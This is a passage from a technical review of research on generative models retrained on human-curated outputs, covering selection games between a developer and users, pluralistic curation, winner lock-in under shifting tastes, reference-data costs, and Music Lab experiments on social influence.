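The first two results fit both the theorems and the rule of highest total reward. They also suggest that the Public's picks influenced later models, because the overlap would have no special advantage if only the Owner's rewards mattered.

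The third result matches the theorem for separate favourites, but it is weak evidence that the Owner has control. The point in the Owner's circle closest to the Public's circle gets a reward of 1 from the Owner and −2 from the Public, for a total of −1. The point in the Public's circle closest to the Owner's has the same total, with the rewards reversed. No point has a higher total, so the preferences are evenly matched and a small advantage could decide the outcome.

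The Owner had at least one advantage besides going first, because it selected from at least 1,000 data points while the Public selected from only 200, and preferences generally have a stronger effect when the pool is larger. The researchers could test the effect of order by giving both players pools of the same size and letting the Public go first in half the runs.

#### Sentence lengths

The second experiment used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and 10,000 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Each player preferred sentences with a certain number of words. In each round, the Owner selected 1,000 sentences, the researchers trained the model on them, and the model generated 2,000 responses. The Public then selected 1,000 of these.

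The main text and the caption of the results figure give different preferred lengths for two of the three scenarios.

| Scenario | Main text | Figure caption |
|---|---|---|
| Same favourites | Both 4 words | Both 4 words |
| Partly shared | Owner 2–4, Public 4–6 | Owner 1–3, Public 3–5 |
| Separate | Owner 1–3, Public 5–6 | Owner 3–4, Public 5–6 |

When both players wanted four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds. When their preferences only partly overlapped, it settled at around three to four words. The main text gives four words as the only length both players wanted, but the caption gives three, so the reported average fits either version only roughly.

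The discrepancy matters most when the two players' preferences do not overlap. The average first moved into the Owner's range and then rose to about four words. If the Owner wanted three or four words, four is the acceptable length closest to what the Public wanted, as the theorem predicts. If the Owner wanted one to three words, four is a compromise outside both players' ranges, which contradicts the theorem. The discussion of the results gives the Owner's range as three to four words, so the caption is more likely to be correct for this scenario.

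An average also can't show which lengths survived. If half the responses had three words and half had five, the average would be four even though no response had four words. The full distribution would show whether the players had compromised or whether both of their preferences had survived.

Falahati and colleagues also describe separate training stages for the Owner and the Public in this experiment. In the game's equations, the model trains only on the Owner's selections. If the model in the experiment trained on both players' selections, the experiment doesn't follow those equations and is closer to the version in which both players' selections count, where the Owner has no guaranteed control.

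### The impossibility theorem

Falahati and colleagues also prove that no version of this game can have three desirable properties at once when the players' favourites differ. Write A_O for the Owner's favourites, A_P for the Public's, p_0 for the starting distribution and p_t for the distribution after t rounds. The properties are:

- **Full coverage.** The lower limits of p_t(A_O \ A_P) and p_t(A_P \ A_O) are both greater than zero, where A_O \ A_P means the favourites of the Owner alone and A_P \ A_O those of the Public alone.
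- **Symmetric influence.** Φ(r_O, r_P, p_0) = Φ(r_P, r_O, p_0), where Φ is the rule that turns the two players' rewards and the starting distribution into the long-run distribution.
- **Independence from the starting distribution.** Any two starting distributions that include every possible output lead to the same long-run distribution.

The theorem applies whenever A_O and A_P differ. According to Falahati and colleagues, designers must therefore accept homogenisation, give one player more influence, or let the starting point shape the result.

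In the paper's other theorems, coverage fails whether the favourites partly overlap or are separate. In the first case only the shared favourites survive, and in the second the Public's favourites disappear. Giving up one of the other two properties would therefore not restore coverage.

When pools are very large and both players' picks count, influence is automatically symmetric because r_O + r_P equals r_P + r_O. Coverage requires at least one output that only the Owner favours and one that only the Public favours to tie for the highest total reward. Tied outputs keep their starting proportions, so the result then depends on the starting distribution. Coverage therefore conflicts with independence, even if symmetric influence isn't required.

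The illustration generator shows what giving up each property would mean in this version:

- **Without coverage,** the generator might produce only ink wash, whatever styles it started with and whichever player had which taste. This may be acceptable if both groups like ink wash almost as much as their favourites, but not if a child's book needs a real ink drawing.
- **Without independence,** a generator that started with 60% watercolours and 40% ink drawings could keep that mix forever. But this requires an exact tie in total reward. A gap of only 0.01 multiplies the odds by 100 in about 460 rounds.
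- **Without symmetric influence,** the developer could count one player's reward twice. This would change which style had the highest total, but coverage would still require a tie, and the tied styles would still keep their starting proportions. Giving up symmetry therefore doesn't solve the problem.

Giving up one property doesn't guarantee the other two either. In the example with pools of two and an even start, all three fail. Ink disappears, so there is no coverage. If the players swapped tastes, ink would win instead, so influence isn't symmetric. Watercolours would lose if they started at 40%, so the result depends on the starting distribution.

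The theorem applies to processes in which every output must pass through both players' selections. Falahati and colleagues describe it too broadly, as covering every recursive curation mechanism based on Bradley-Terry choices. Pluralistic curation also uses such choices, but it can keep both players' favourites because each selection follows only one preference.

### Can the order be fair?

A companion theorem concerns the order of selection directly. Falahati and colleagues prove that no "asymmetric sequential" process can satisfy all of these conditions:

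- **Influence parity:** the long-run result is the same whether the Owner or the Public selects first.
- **Pareto optimality:** no other distribution would give one player a higher average reward without giving the other a lower one. (The published formula omits the requirement that someone be strictly better off, but this is the standard meaning.)
- **Uniqueness:** each pair of reward functions leads to one result, whatever the starting distribution and however the process breaks ties.

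They attribute the conflict to a first-mover advantage that grows over time. But if "asymmetric" means that the order changes the result, influence parity fails by definition. If it means only that the players take turns, very large pools come close to satisfying all three conditions. The order doesn't affect the result after full rounds. The outcome is Pareto optimal because any change that helped one player without hurting the other would raise the total reward, which is already at its maximum.

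Uniqueness also holds unless several outputs tie for the highest total, in which case their shares depend on the starting distribution. The theorem requires uniqueness for every possible pair of reward functions, so these ties are enough to make the conditions incompatible. This problem is much narrower than a lasting advantage for whoever selects first.

The conflict is more serious with small pools. In the example with pools of two, both the order of selection and the starting share can change the winner. A developer could reduce the effect of order by using larger pools. Alternating which player goes first would be less reliable, because someone still has to make the very first selection.

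### Does it pay to choose honestly?

Falahati and colleagues prove one more fairness result, about strategic behaviour. They conclude that neither player can increase its long-run average reward by selecting according to false preferences.

This is true if the Owner has the control that the theorem for separate favourites gives it. In that case, the Owner already gets its favourites, and the Public gets the best it can from among them. It is also true if only the Owner's picks train the model, since the Public then cannot affect the result.

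It is not true if both players' picks count. In the Bradley-Terry model, a player with a stronger preference picks its favourite more consistently, so a player can exaggerate its preference by picking its favourite more often than it honestly would. Suppose the pools are very large, the Owner values watercolour 1 point more than ink, and the Public values ink 1.5 points more than watercolour. Ink takes over if both select honestly, but the Owner can make watercolour take over by selecting as though its gap were 2 points.

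The Public can use the same tactic. Suppose pools hold two images, ink and watercolour start with equal shares, and the Owner and the Public each pick their favourite from 75% of mixed pairs. Only watercolours remain in the end. If the Public's members agree to pick ink from every mixed pair, ink takes over instead, from any starting share above zero. Users who coordinate their votes in this way can therefore gain more influence than the same number of users voting honestly, even when the developer always selects first.

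## Can alternating between preferences prevent collapse?

A retraining loop can keep two groups' favourites indefinitely if each selection follows one group's preference instead of satisfying both. Falahati and colleagues proved this for pluralistic curation, in which each selection follows one preference with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. How well this protects a minority depends on how often selections follow its preference, how decisively people choose and how many candidates they choose from. A group whose preference is followed in 30% of selections may end up with either nearly 30% of the outputs or none.

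### Adding preferences instead of multiplying them

One preference judges each whole pool of candidates, and the rest of the loop works as it does with a single chooser. With very large pools, each round gives

p_new(x) = p_old(x) × [q × e^r1(x)/Z1 + (1 − q) × e^r2(x)/Z2]

Here r1 and r2 are the two groups' rewards, and Z1 and Z2 are the averages of e^r1 and e^r2 over the old model's outputs.

When every output must pass both groups' selections, the two weights multiply, so one group's dislike can cancel the other's enthusiasm. Pluralistic curation adds the weights instead. The table shows a case where the two rules give different results.

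| Style | e^r for watercolour fans | e^r for ink fans | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watercolour | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Ink wash | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.61 |
| Ink drawing | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If outputs must pass both selections, ink wash takes over because it has the highest product of scores. If the groups instead alternate with q at 50%, and the model produces watercolours and ink drawings equally often, Z1 and Z2 are both 2. Ink wash's share is then multiplied by 1.9/2 = 0.95 each round, so it slowly disappears while both groups keep their favourites. If ink wash had scored above 2 with both groups, it would have spread instead.

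The shares stabilise because each output is more likely to be picked when its kind is rare. As ink drawings become scarcer, Z2 falls, and ink fans concentrate their picks on the few that remain.

Alternating between preferences prevents collapse only if the same preference applies to the whole pool. In Zhao and colleagues' model, each candidate instead gets its own random reaction. Suppose each reaction has a 70% chance of coming from a watercolour fan. The average of e^r is then 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 for watercolour and 1.6 for ink, so watercolour takes over completely. With the same mix of people but one person judging each pool, ink keeps 10% of the outputs.

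### How the proof works

Falahati and colleagues define a group's favourites as all outputs whose reward is within a small margin, ε, of the group's highest. They assume that the two groups' favourites don't overlap and that the first model can produce both.

The proof begins with the outputs that neither group favours. If each round multiplies their probability by at most some fixed number below 1, their combined share shrinks exponentially. For example, the probability of a collage with an e^r of 1 for both groups would halve in every round if the rest of the model's output was split evenly between watercolour and ink. The theorem assumes this decline rather than deriving it from the groups' tastes. A popular compromise would violate the assumption, and Falahati and colleagues say the analysis should then treat it as a further set of favourites.

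The remaining question is how the two sets of favourites divide the output. Here the proof uses leakage, which measures how much one group's preference also rewards the other group's favourites. If the gap in group 1's reward between the two sets is at least Δ1 − 2ε, its leakage factor is

κ1 = e^−(Δ1 − 2ε)

and κ2 is the same quantity for group 2. With two outputs and reward odds of 3 to 1, both factors are 1/3. If the share of group 1's favourites settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1, that value must lie between

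(q − κ1)/(1 − κ1) and q/(1 − κ2)

When q is 50% and both factors are 1/3, the limits are 25% and 75%. If the reward odds are 99 to 1, the limits narrow to about 49.5% and 50.5%. Both limits approach q as leakage approaches zero.

For two outputs and equally strong tastes, the large-pool equation also gives the exact result. If w is the reward odds, group 1's favourite settles at

(q(w + 1) − 1)/(w − 1)

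or at 0% or 100% if the formula goes outside that range. The table shows the final share of a group's favourite.

| How often people pick their favourite over the other style | Group decides 50% of selections | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 50% | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 99% | 50% | 39.8% | 29.6% | 19.4% | 9.2% |

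A group's favourite style survives only if the group makes a larger share of the selections than the share in which people pick against their own taste. If people choose the other style 25% of the time, a group must make more than 25% of the selections. When tastes are mild, people often choose the other style, so a minority can lose its favourite because the majority's more frequent picks outweigh its own.

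### Is the result a fair bargain?

Falahati and colleagues describe the long-run mixture as a weighted Nash bargaining solution. In Nash's theory, two parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. The weighted version raises the first party's gain to the power q and the second's to the power 1 − q, so a larger q gives the first party more influence.

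In their version, the worst case for each group is a model that produces only the other group's favourites. If a share α of outputs are group 1's favourites, its gain is α times a constant, and group 2's gain is (1 − α) times another constant. The constants don't affect where the maximum lies, so the solution is the α that maximises

α^q × (1 − α)^(1 − q)

and that is α = q.

The theorem covers only mixtures of the two sets of favourites, so it can't show that a mixture is a better bargain than a compromise such as ink wash. The proof also requires each group's reward to be constant within each set of favourites, and the loop approaches q only as leakage approaches zero. With reward odds of 3 to 1 and q at 30%, for example, the bargaining solution is 30%, but the loop settles at 10%. Even in the ideal case, the bargain is only as fair as q, which someone chose before the process began.

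Older work on dividing budgets supports a more general bargaining interpretation. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) describes a procedure that repeatedly adjusts each project's share of a budget, and notes that Cover studied the same procedure in 1984 for investment portfolios. It has the same form as the large-pool equation if a group's utility from an output is e^r instead of r. With a finite number of outputs, the loop therefore maximises

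q × ln(average of e^r1) + (1 − q) × ln(average of e^r2)

from any start that gives every output some probability. This is also a weighted Nash product, but with zero as the point of no agreement. It gives the correct 10% in the example above, and it covers compromises as well as favourites.

### A counterexample to the impossibility theorem

Pluralistic curation can combine full coverage, symmetric influence and independence from the starting distribution, the three properties in Falahati and colleagues' impossibility theorem. An example with two outputs shows how.

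Let s be the share of watercolours, with reward odds of 3 to 1 for each group's favourite, q at 50% and very large pools. Watercolour fans select a watercolour with probability 3s/(1 + 2s), and ink fans do so with probability s/(3 − 2s). Averaging the two gives

s_new = s × [1.5/(1 + 2s) + 0.5/(3 − 2s)]

The share stays the same only at 0, one half and 1. It rises when it is between 0 and one half, because the bracket is greater than 1, and falls when it is between one half and 1, because the bracket is less than 1. It can't jump past one half, because s_new increases with s and equals one half when s does. If watercolours start at 10%, their share reaches 14% after one round, 34% after five and 46% after ten. If they start at 90%, it falls to 54% after ten rounds.

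Every start strictly between 0 and 1 therefore leads to an even split, so the result does not depend on the starting distribution. Both groups' favourites survive, so coverage holds. Swapping the groups' tastes changes nothing, so influence is symmetric. The theorem therefore applies to loops in which every output must pass both selections, but not to every loop that uses Bradley-Terry choices.

The example also doesn't depend on having only two outputs. By Cover's result, the long-run mixture is independent of the starting distribution whenever the Nash product has a single maximum, which *Funding Public Projects* says is the generic case. But pluralistic curation doesn't guarantee all three properties, because influence isn't symmetric when q differs from 50%, and coverage fails if a compromise takes over.

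### Small pools weaken the protection

When a style is rare, most small pools don't contain it, so even its most loyal fans often have to pick something else. Selecting from pools of K outputs can make an output at most K times as common each round. A group that makes fewer than one in K selections therefore can't sustain its favourite, however strong its preference, unless the other group sometimes picks it too.

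For two outputs and equally strong tastes, the smallest share of selections that a group must exceed is

1/K + (1 − 2/K) × m

where m is the chance that someone picks their less preferred style from a mixed pair.

| How often people pick their favourite over the other style | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 10 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 37.5% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% | 30% | 18% | 10% |
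| 99% | 50% | 25.5% | 10.8% | 1% |

Pairs give a minority no protection. Even if one group decides only 51% of selections, its favourite eventually takes over. At exactly 50%, the model's starting mix never changes.

This matters for services such as Midjourney, where each user judges all four images in a grid by their own taste. Retraining on those picks would be a natural form of pluralistic curation. But if users who favour a style made a fifth of the picks, that style would still disappear from the answers to a general prompt, because a fifth is below every threshold in the K = 4 column. Users could still get the style by naming it in the prompt, since the retraining loop acts on each prompt separately.

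### Do the experiments confirm it?

#### Points on a plane

Falahati and colleagues first tested a simple model that generates points. Each preference rewarded points close to its own centre, and the reward fell with the square of the distance. They ran 50 rounds with pools of 100. The model kept a cluster near each centre when the preferences alternated, but collapsed into one narrow cluster when there was only one preference. The researchers helped the alternating version by allowing it exactly two clusters after the tenth round, a hint that real developers would not have.

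They then moved the centres closer together. At a distance of about 2, the two clusters merged into a compromise between the centres. With equal influence, the large-pool equation also predicts that points midway between the centres take over, but only when the distance is at most √2, or about 1.41. At 1.5, the model should produce two clusters only about 0.8 apart, which would be easy to mistake for one. At 2, the clusters should be about 1.9 apart.

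Leakage causes the merger. When the centres are close, each group gives a high reward to points near the other group's centre and an even higher one to points in between. Both groups then get something close to what they want, but the model's outputs lose their variety.

The researchers also ran the large-pool equation directly. The final shares typically differed from q by 0.7 percentage points when the centres were 2 apart, and by 13 points when they were 1 apart. These runs check the mathematics but don't test whether real training follows it. The researchers write that unfavoured outputs disappear much faster when the centres are further apart, but the rates in their table are almost the same at every distance, so this result is unclear.

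#### Images

The main image test repeated Ferbach and colleagues' set-up on CIFAR-10, with 25 rounds of retraining. Each preference rewarded images that a classifier assigned to one class, such as aeroplanes. The table shows the results when all preferences had equal influence. Entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, so the effective number of classes is e raised to the entropy.

| Preferences | Class entropy | Effective number of classes | FID |
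|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 1.03 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 1.098 | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| 3 | 1.357 | 3.9 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 1.670 | 5.3 | 44.5 |
| 5 | 1.687 | 5.4 | 35.9 |

Using more preferences preserved more classes, but this was partly built into the test because each added preference rewarded another class. Variety within classes is more informative. It rose from 0.05 with one preference to 0.72 with two, even though neither preference rewarded it.

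Falahati and colleagues also present the falling FID (Fréchet inception distance) as an improvement in quality. FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, and lower is better. The real set contains all ten classes equally, so a model that produces only perfect aeroplanes gets a poor score. Ferbach and colleagues found that FID worsened in their own tests mainly because the class shares became unequal. The lower FID here may therefore mostly reflect the wider range of classes, which makes it weak evidence that individual pictures improved.

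The result with two preferences also departs from the theory. Entropy over two classes is at most 0.693, so a value of 1.098 means that classes neither preference favoured were still present after 25 rounds.

#### Why did the 30% minority vanish?

The researchers then gave the two preferences unequal influence.

| Selections decided by the minority preference | Class entropy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.032 |
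| 10% | 0.010 |
| 20% | 0.113 |
| 30% | 0.036 |
| 40% | 0.791 |
| 50% | 1.098 |

If only the majority's and minority's classes remained, an entropy of 0.036 means that the minority's class made up about 0.6% of the output. A 30% share would have given an entropy of 0.61. Falahati and colleagues attribute the low entropy to one preference dominating, but their theory predicts a minority share close to q when leakage is low. Leakage should have been very low if they kept Ferbach and colleagues' reward scale of 5. At that scale, people would pick their favourite class over another 99.3% of the time, and the minority's class would settle at 29.7% with very large pools.

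Small pools could plausibly explain why a group deciding 30% of selections failed to keep its class while one deciding 40% succeeded. The paper doesn't give the pool size for this test. With pools of three and the same reward scale, a group would need to decide about 34% of selections to keep its class. With pools of four the threshold would be about 25%, but a minority deciding 30% could still fail. When rare, its class would grow by only 18% per round, so a model that under-produced it by more than about 15% each round would lose it.

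Chance may also have affected the results. Entropy was higher when the minority decided 20% of selections than when it decided 30%, which neither the theory nor a simple threshold explains. Repeating the test with several stated pool sizes would help distinguish between these explanations.

#### Learned rewards and text

Another image test replaced the class preferences with three reward models that score pictures: PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION Aesthetic Score. FID fell from roughly 60–72 with one reward model to 52–58 with two and 44 with all three. When the researchers left out the aesthetic score, its variance fell to about the level seen with a single reward model. Alternation thus preserved variety mainly on the criteria it included.

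For text, Falahati and colleagues retrained a small version of GPT-2 for 20 rounds, using two preferences that each favored a different target length. The further apart the targets were, the higher the entropy of the output lengths remained. They take this as evidence against collapse to one compromise length. But a single broad peak between the targets could also have high entropy, so high entropy alone can't show that both preferred lengths survived. The procedure also added new outputs to the existing pool instead of replacing it, which slows any collapse.

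A test on Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, came closer to how developers train chatbots. Over 30 rounds, one reward model selected for helpfulness and another for safety. Selecting for either quality alone made the other worse, while alternating kept both at competitive levels. About 60% of two-word sequences were distinct with alternation, compared with 47–49% for a single reward. This is encouraging evidence for balancing two goals, but these percentages measure only variety in wording. The test also doesn't show what happens when two groups of people want different answers, because one answer can be both helpful and safe.

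### Who sets q?

*Embrace the Diversity*, an earlier workshop version of the work on pluralistic curation by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, presents q as a single setting that gives fine control over the balance. With very large pools and reward odds of 3 to 1, each extra percentage point of q adds two points to the favoured style's final share. Raising q from 50% to 60% moves watercolours from 50% to 70% of the output. At 75%, ink drawings eventually disappear, so a developer could remove a style without banning it.

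A developer who sets q must also decide which preferences are on the list. If the only options are watercolour and ink, people who love collages have no influence, even if q exactly matches the ratio of watercolour fans to ink fans. If the preferences on the list are reward models trained on pooled ratings, a minority may already have lost its influence before alternation begins.

If the developer trains on whatever users pick, users' activity determines q instead. If a tenth of the users made half of the picks, they would have the influence of half the population. Someone could also manipulate the balance. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* points out that real curation is often noisy or deliberately manipulated.

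Fixing q in advance limits what a group can gain by exaggerating its preferences. In the example with reward odds of 3 to 1 and equal influence, watercolour fans who always picked watercolours would raise their style's share from 50% to 75%. If ink fans then always picked ink, the share would return to 50%. When every output must pass both selections, a group that exaggerates enough can eliminate the other's favourite. But if q depends on activity, a group can gain the same power by opening more accounts.

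## How far do the starting point and early leads decide the outcome?

Two copies of an image generator can end up with opposite styles even if their users begin with identical tastes. Four things can cause this: the mix of outputs that the first model produces, the order in which people make their picks, luck when each round uses few picks, and tastes that shift toward what people see. If tastes shift toward the model's outputs, an early lead can become permanent. Enough reference data prevents this, but the existing proof covers only loops that train on almost no curated output.

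### The starting mix and the order of selection

With one chooser and fixed preferences, the starting mix rarely decides what survives, but it strongly affects how long the favourite takes to win. Suppose the favourite starts as one output in a million, and choosing from very large pools raises its odds by 10% each round. It needs about 145 rounds to become as common as all other outputs combined. After 20 rounds, it is still fewer than seven outputs in a million, so a developer who stopped there would not notice that people liked it best.

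The order of selection matters less. When a developer and its users take turns, which side goes first changes the winner only if the pools are small and the two sides are closely matched.

### Luck can remove an output that people like

Suppose users like watercolours and ink drawings equally, the model produces them equally often, and the developer trains each new model on 100 picks. The first 100 picks will split 55/45 or more unevenly about 37% of the time. If they include 55 watercolours, the next model produces watercolours 55% of the time. Users have no preference that would move the share back towards 50%, so the next batch varies around 55 watercolours instead of 50.

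The share keeps changing randomly like this until one style disappears, which takes about 140 rounds on average. Each style is equally likely to survive. The average is about 14 rounds with 10 picks per round and about 3,500 rounds with 2,500 picks. Chance is therefore mainly a risk to diversity when batches are small or an output is already rare.

It can also override a mild preference. If users choose watercolour over ink 50.25% of the time, with 100 picks per round and very large pools, ink still takes over in about 27% of cases.

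A style that has disappeared cannot return if the model trains only on its own outputs. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from one round of training to estimate the chance that a rare kind of output will disappear within a given number of rounds.

A software setting can make such losses happen much faster. *Break Step* (2026) retrained models on their own outputs. Seven of them lost diversity when the sampler reused the same random draws in every generation, but kept it when each generation used fresh draws. Reused draws push the model in the same direction each time, whereas the effects of fresh draws partly cancel out.

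### When tastes follow the model

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, by Wei, Xie and colleagues, drops the assumption that tastes stay fixed. It describes each output by a list of numbers, called its features, and users' shared taste by another list, w. An output's reward is the dot product of the two lists, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when they match more closely. Each round has three steps:

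1. Users pick one output from each pool of K, with a chance proportional to e^(τ × reward). A higher τ means more decisive choices.
2. The developer trains the next model on a mixture of these picks (a share η) and reference data (the remaining 1 − η).
3. Users' taste moves a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

The first two steps follow the same rule as the loop with reference data and fixed tastes. The third step is new:

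w_new = (1 − β) × w_old + β × (average features of the new model's outputs)

Suppose watercolour has the features (1, 0) and ink has (0, 1). Users start with no preference, and the first model produces 60% watercolours. There is no reference data, pools are very large, τ is 1 and β is 0.1. Users see more watercolours than ink, so they come to like watercolours slightly more, and their picks then make watercolours even more common. Watercolours reach 80% of the output after 10 rounds and 99.7% after 20. If users' tastes were fixed, the mix would stay at 60/40. If the first model had produced 40% watercolours, the same users would have ended up with ink.

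A head start can even outweigh a slight initial preference. If watercolours start at 60%, they still take over when users at first choose ink over watercolour 51% of the time, but ink takes over if users at first choose it 55% of the time.

#### Winner lock-in

Wei, Xie and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any output with distinct features can end up as the only one left if it starts far enough ahead and users' taste already matches it closely. They call this "winner lock-in". The combined share of all other outputs then shrinks exponentially, and users' taste approaches the winner's features.

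The proof requires a very large lead, but the calculation above shows that a much smaller one can be enough. With two styles and τ at 1, the proof requires watercolours to start above 87.5% of the output when pools are very large, and above 95.3% with pools of two.

The paper also states that any output with even a slight advantage under users' current taste eventually dominates. The theorem doesn't prove this, and the example contradicts it, since ink loses despite a 51% preference.

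The model also allows any output to win, because all feature lists have the same length and every output therefore earns the highest possible reward once users' taste matches it. A blurry picture could become a permanent winner as easily as a sharp one. If people keep disliking blur no matter how often they see it, fewer outputs could become permanent winners. The model leaves out boredom, which would push tastes away from whatever had become common.

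### How much reference data removes the dependence?

With enough reference data, Wei, Xie and colleagues prove, the model and users' taste approach the same long-run result from every starting point. Their condition is

η × (L_p + 2 × L_w) < 1

where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ). L_p limits how much a change in the current model's outputs can alter the picks, and L_w does the same for a change in taste. When the condition holds, each round brings any two histories closer together, so they must end in the same place.

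This condition is very strict. With τ at 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109, so curated outputs can make up at most 0.28% of the training data, or 14 images in a set of 5,000. Even if tastes never changed, the limit would be 0.72%.

The proof is cautious, so these figures are not estimates of how much reference data a real loop needs. The equations can be solved exactly when there are two styles, τ is 1, the pools are very large and the reference data is evenly mixed. For this case, the table shows the long-run share of watercolours when users start with no preference.

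| Reference data in each round | Watercolours start at 60% | Watercolours start at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| 30% | 65.4% | 34.6% |
| 34% or more | 50% | 50% |

The outcome stops depending on the starting point once reference data makes up a third of each round, far less than the 99.72% that the proof requires. More decisive choices raise the share needed, to about 71% when τ is 5.

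#### Do the tests confirm the proof?

The tests used a τ of 5, and at that value the proof holds only if curated outputs make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. They made up at least 10% in the tests on both CIFAR-10 and AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, except in a control that used none. The tests therefore can't confirm the theorem, but they can show whether reference data helps outside the conditions it covers.

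In the main image test, the researchers retrained a model for 20 rounds on 5,000 images per round. Simulated users preferred aeroplanes in one run and cats in another. Without reference data, aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% of the output in the first run, and cats came to dominate the second. With 90% reference data, both runs stayed close to an even mix of the ten classes.

This is weak evidence about early leads, because the runs started with different tastes, not different mixes of images. With β at 0.01, users' tastes could move at most 18% of the way from their starting points in 20 rounds, so fixed tastes would have led to much the same results.

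The even mix with 90% reference data is also unsurprising. If the model reproduces its training data, an even reference set keeps each class between 9% and 19% of the output. A stronger test would start users with no preference, give two copies of the model different mixes of images, and let tastes change faster.

The text test, which used GPT-2, gave similar results. When users preferred sports and there was no reference data, sports articles rose to over 90% of the output within ten rounds. But even when GPT-2 trained only on evenly mixed reference data, it didn't produce the four categories equally often, so the theory's assumption of exact training did not hold.

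### Choosing the reference data

Once the result no longer depends on the starting point, it depends heavily on the reference data. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) shows that if the real data added in each round is biased, recursive training converges to the biased distribution.

Wei, Xie and colleagues treat the choice of reference data as a cost problem. The developer lists the kinds of output to protect, sets a minimum share for each and estimates what each kind of real example costs. The developer then uses a linear program, a standard method for minimising cost under constraints, to find the cheapest reference data for each possible value of η. The data must meet the minimums even if users' picks contribute as little as possible to the protected kinds.

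In the CIFAR-10 experiment, frogs, horses, ships and trucks must each make up at least 8% of the 5,000 training images, or 400 images. Real images of these four classes cost 25 to 30 units, while those of aeroplanes and cars cost 1. The cheapest plan therefore buys about 400 images of each of the four classes, whatever the value of η, and fills any remaining reference places with cars.

| Reference data | Share of each round | Cost per round | Protected classes after 20 rounds |
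|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9–7.7% |
| Even mix of classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7–11.3% |
| Cheapest plan | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4–11.3% |

The minimum shares don't depend on the demanding proof of a single long-run result. If the model copies its training mix, including 400 frog images in every set of 5,000 guarantees at least 8% frogs from the first round onwards. Whoever lists the protected outputs decides which classes get this guarantee. The cheapest plan includes no reference images of aeroplanes, birds, cats, deer or dogs, so those classes depend entirely on users' picks.

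The guarantee is weaker when a model copies its training data poorly. In the AG News test, the goal was 15% world news. GPT-2 produced only about 37.5% of the amount the theory predicted, so the researchers raised the target in the calculation to 40%. The final share was 14%, still slightly below the goal.

### Do early leads matter among real people?

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) provides direct evidence that early popularity can change what succeeds. It describes Music Lab, an online experiment in which participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Across two versions of the experiment, there were 14,341 participants. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

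In each version, the researchers randomly divided the people who saw download counts among eight "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in every world, and participants saw only the counts from their own world. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar participants, comparing them showed how differently the same market could develop.

Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that people in the first version of their experiment, which arranged the songs randomly, had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song, compared with 7% for a song of average popularity. In the second version, which ranked the songs by downloads, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

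Success also became more unequal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal downloads and approaches 1 if one song gets them all. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds in the first version and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. In the second version, it was 0.19 among people who chose without seeing download counts.

A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. Ranking the songs by popularity increased the variation between worlds by about 50%, although the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

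#### Attention or taste?

Early popularity seems to have changed what people tried more than what they liked. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and found that download counts affected which songs people sampled, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. This mechanism differs from the drifting tastes in the model by Wei, Xie and colleagues.

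A follow-up by Salganik and Watts with 2,930 mostly older participants fits this account. Success was about as unequal as in the second version, but more predictable. The researchers suggest this was because participants listened to about twice as many songs, so good ones were less likely to go unnoticed.

For image generators, the closest parallel is a public gallery that ranks pictures by votes. A user who chooses from a grid of four pictures sees all of them, so popularity has less effect on which ones the user notices.

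#### Can a false lead correct itself?

*Leading the Herd Astray* tested false popularity in the same kind of music market, with 12,207 participants. The researchers reversed the songs' popularity rankings, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

But a worse option can lose its early lead. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how the better option can recover if enough people ignore the crowd, because their choices give later people a reason to do the same.

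*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment on a real website in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave an initial upvote or downvote to some of more than 100,000 comments. An initial upvote made further upvotes more likely, while an initial downvote attracted more downvotes but also enough upvotes to cancel its effect.

Recovery may be harder for an unpopular style in a retraining loop than for an unpopular song on the Music Lab website. All 48 songs stayed on the website however few people chose them, but a retrained model may almost stop producing an unpopular style, leaving users little chance to rediscover it.

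### Remix contests drift towards common themes

Artbreeder, a website for making AI art, holds daily contests that each start from one image. Users make new images by combining any of the entries, with or without a text prompt. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026) analysed 130,882 images from 368 contests in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*. They report that as contests went on, images became simpler and less novel and converged on common themes, such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture.

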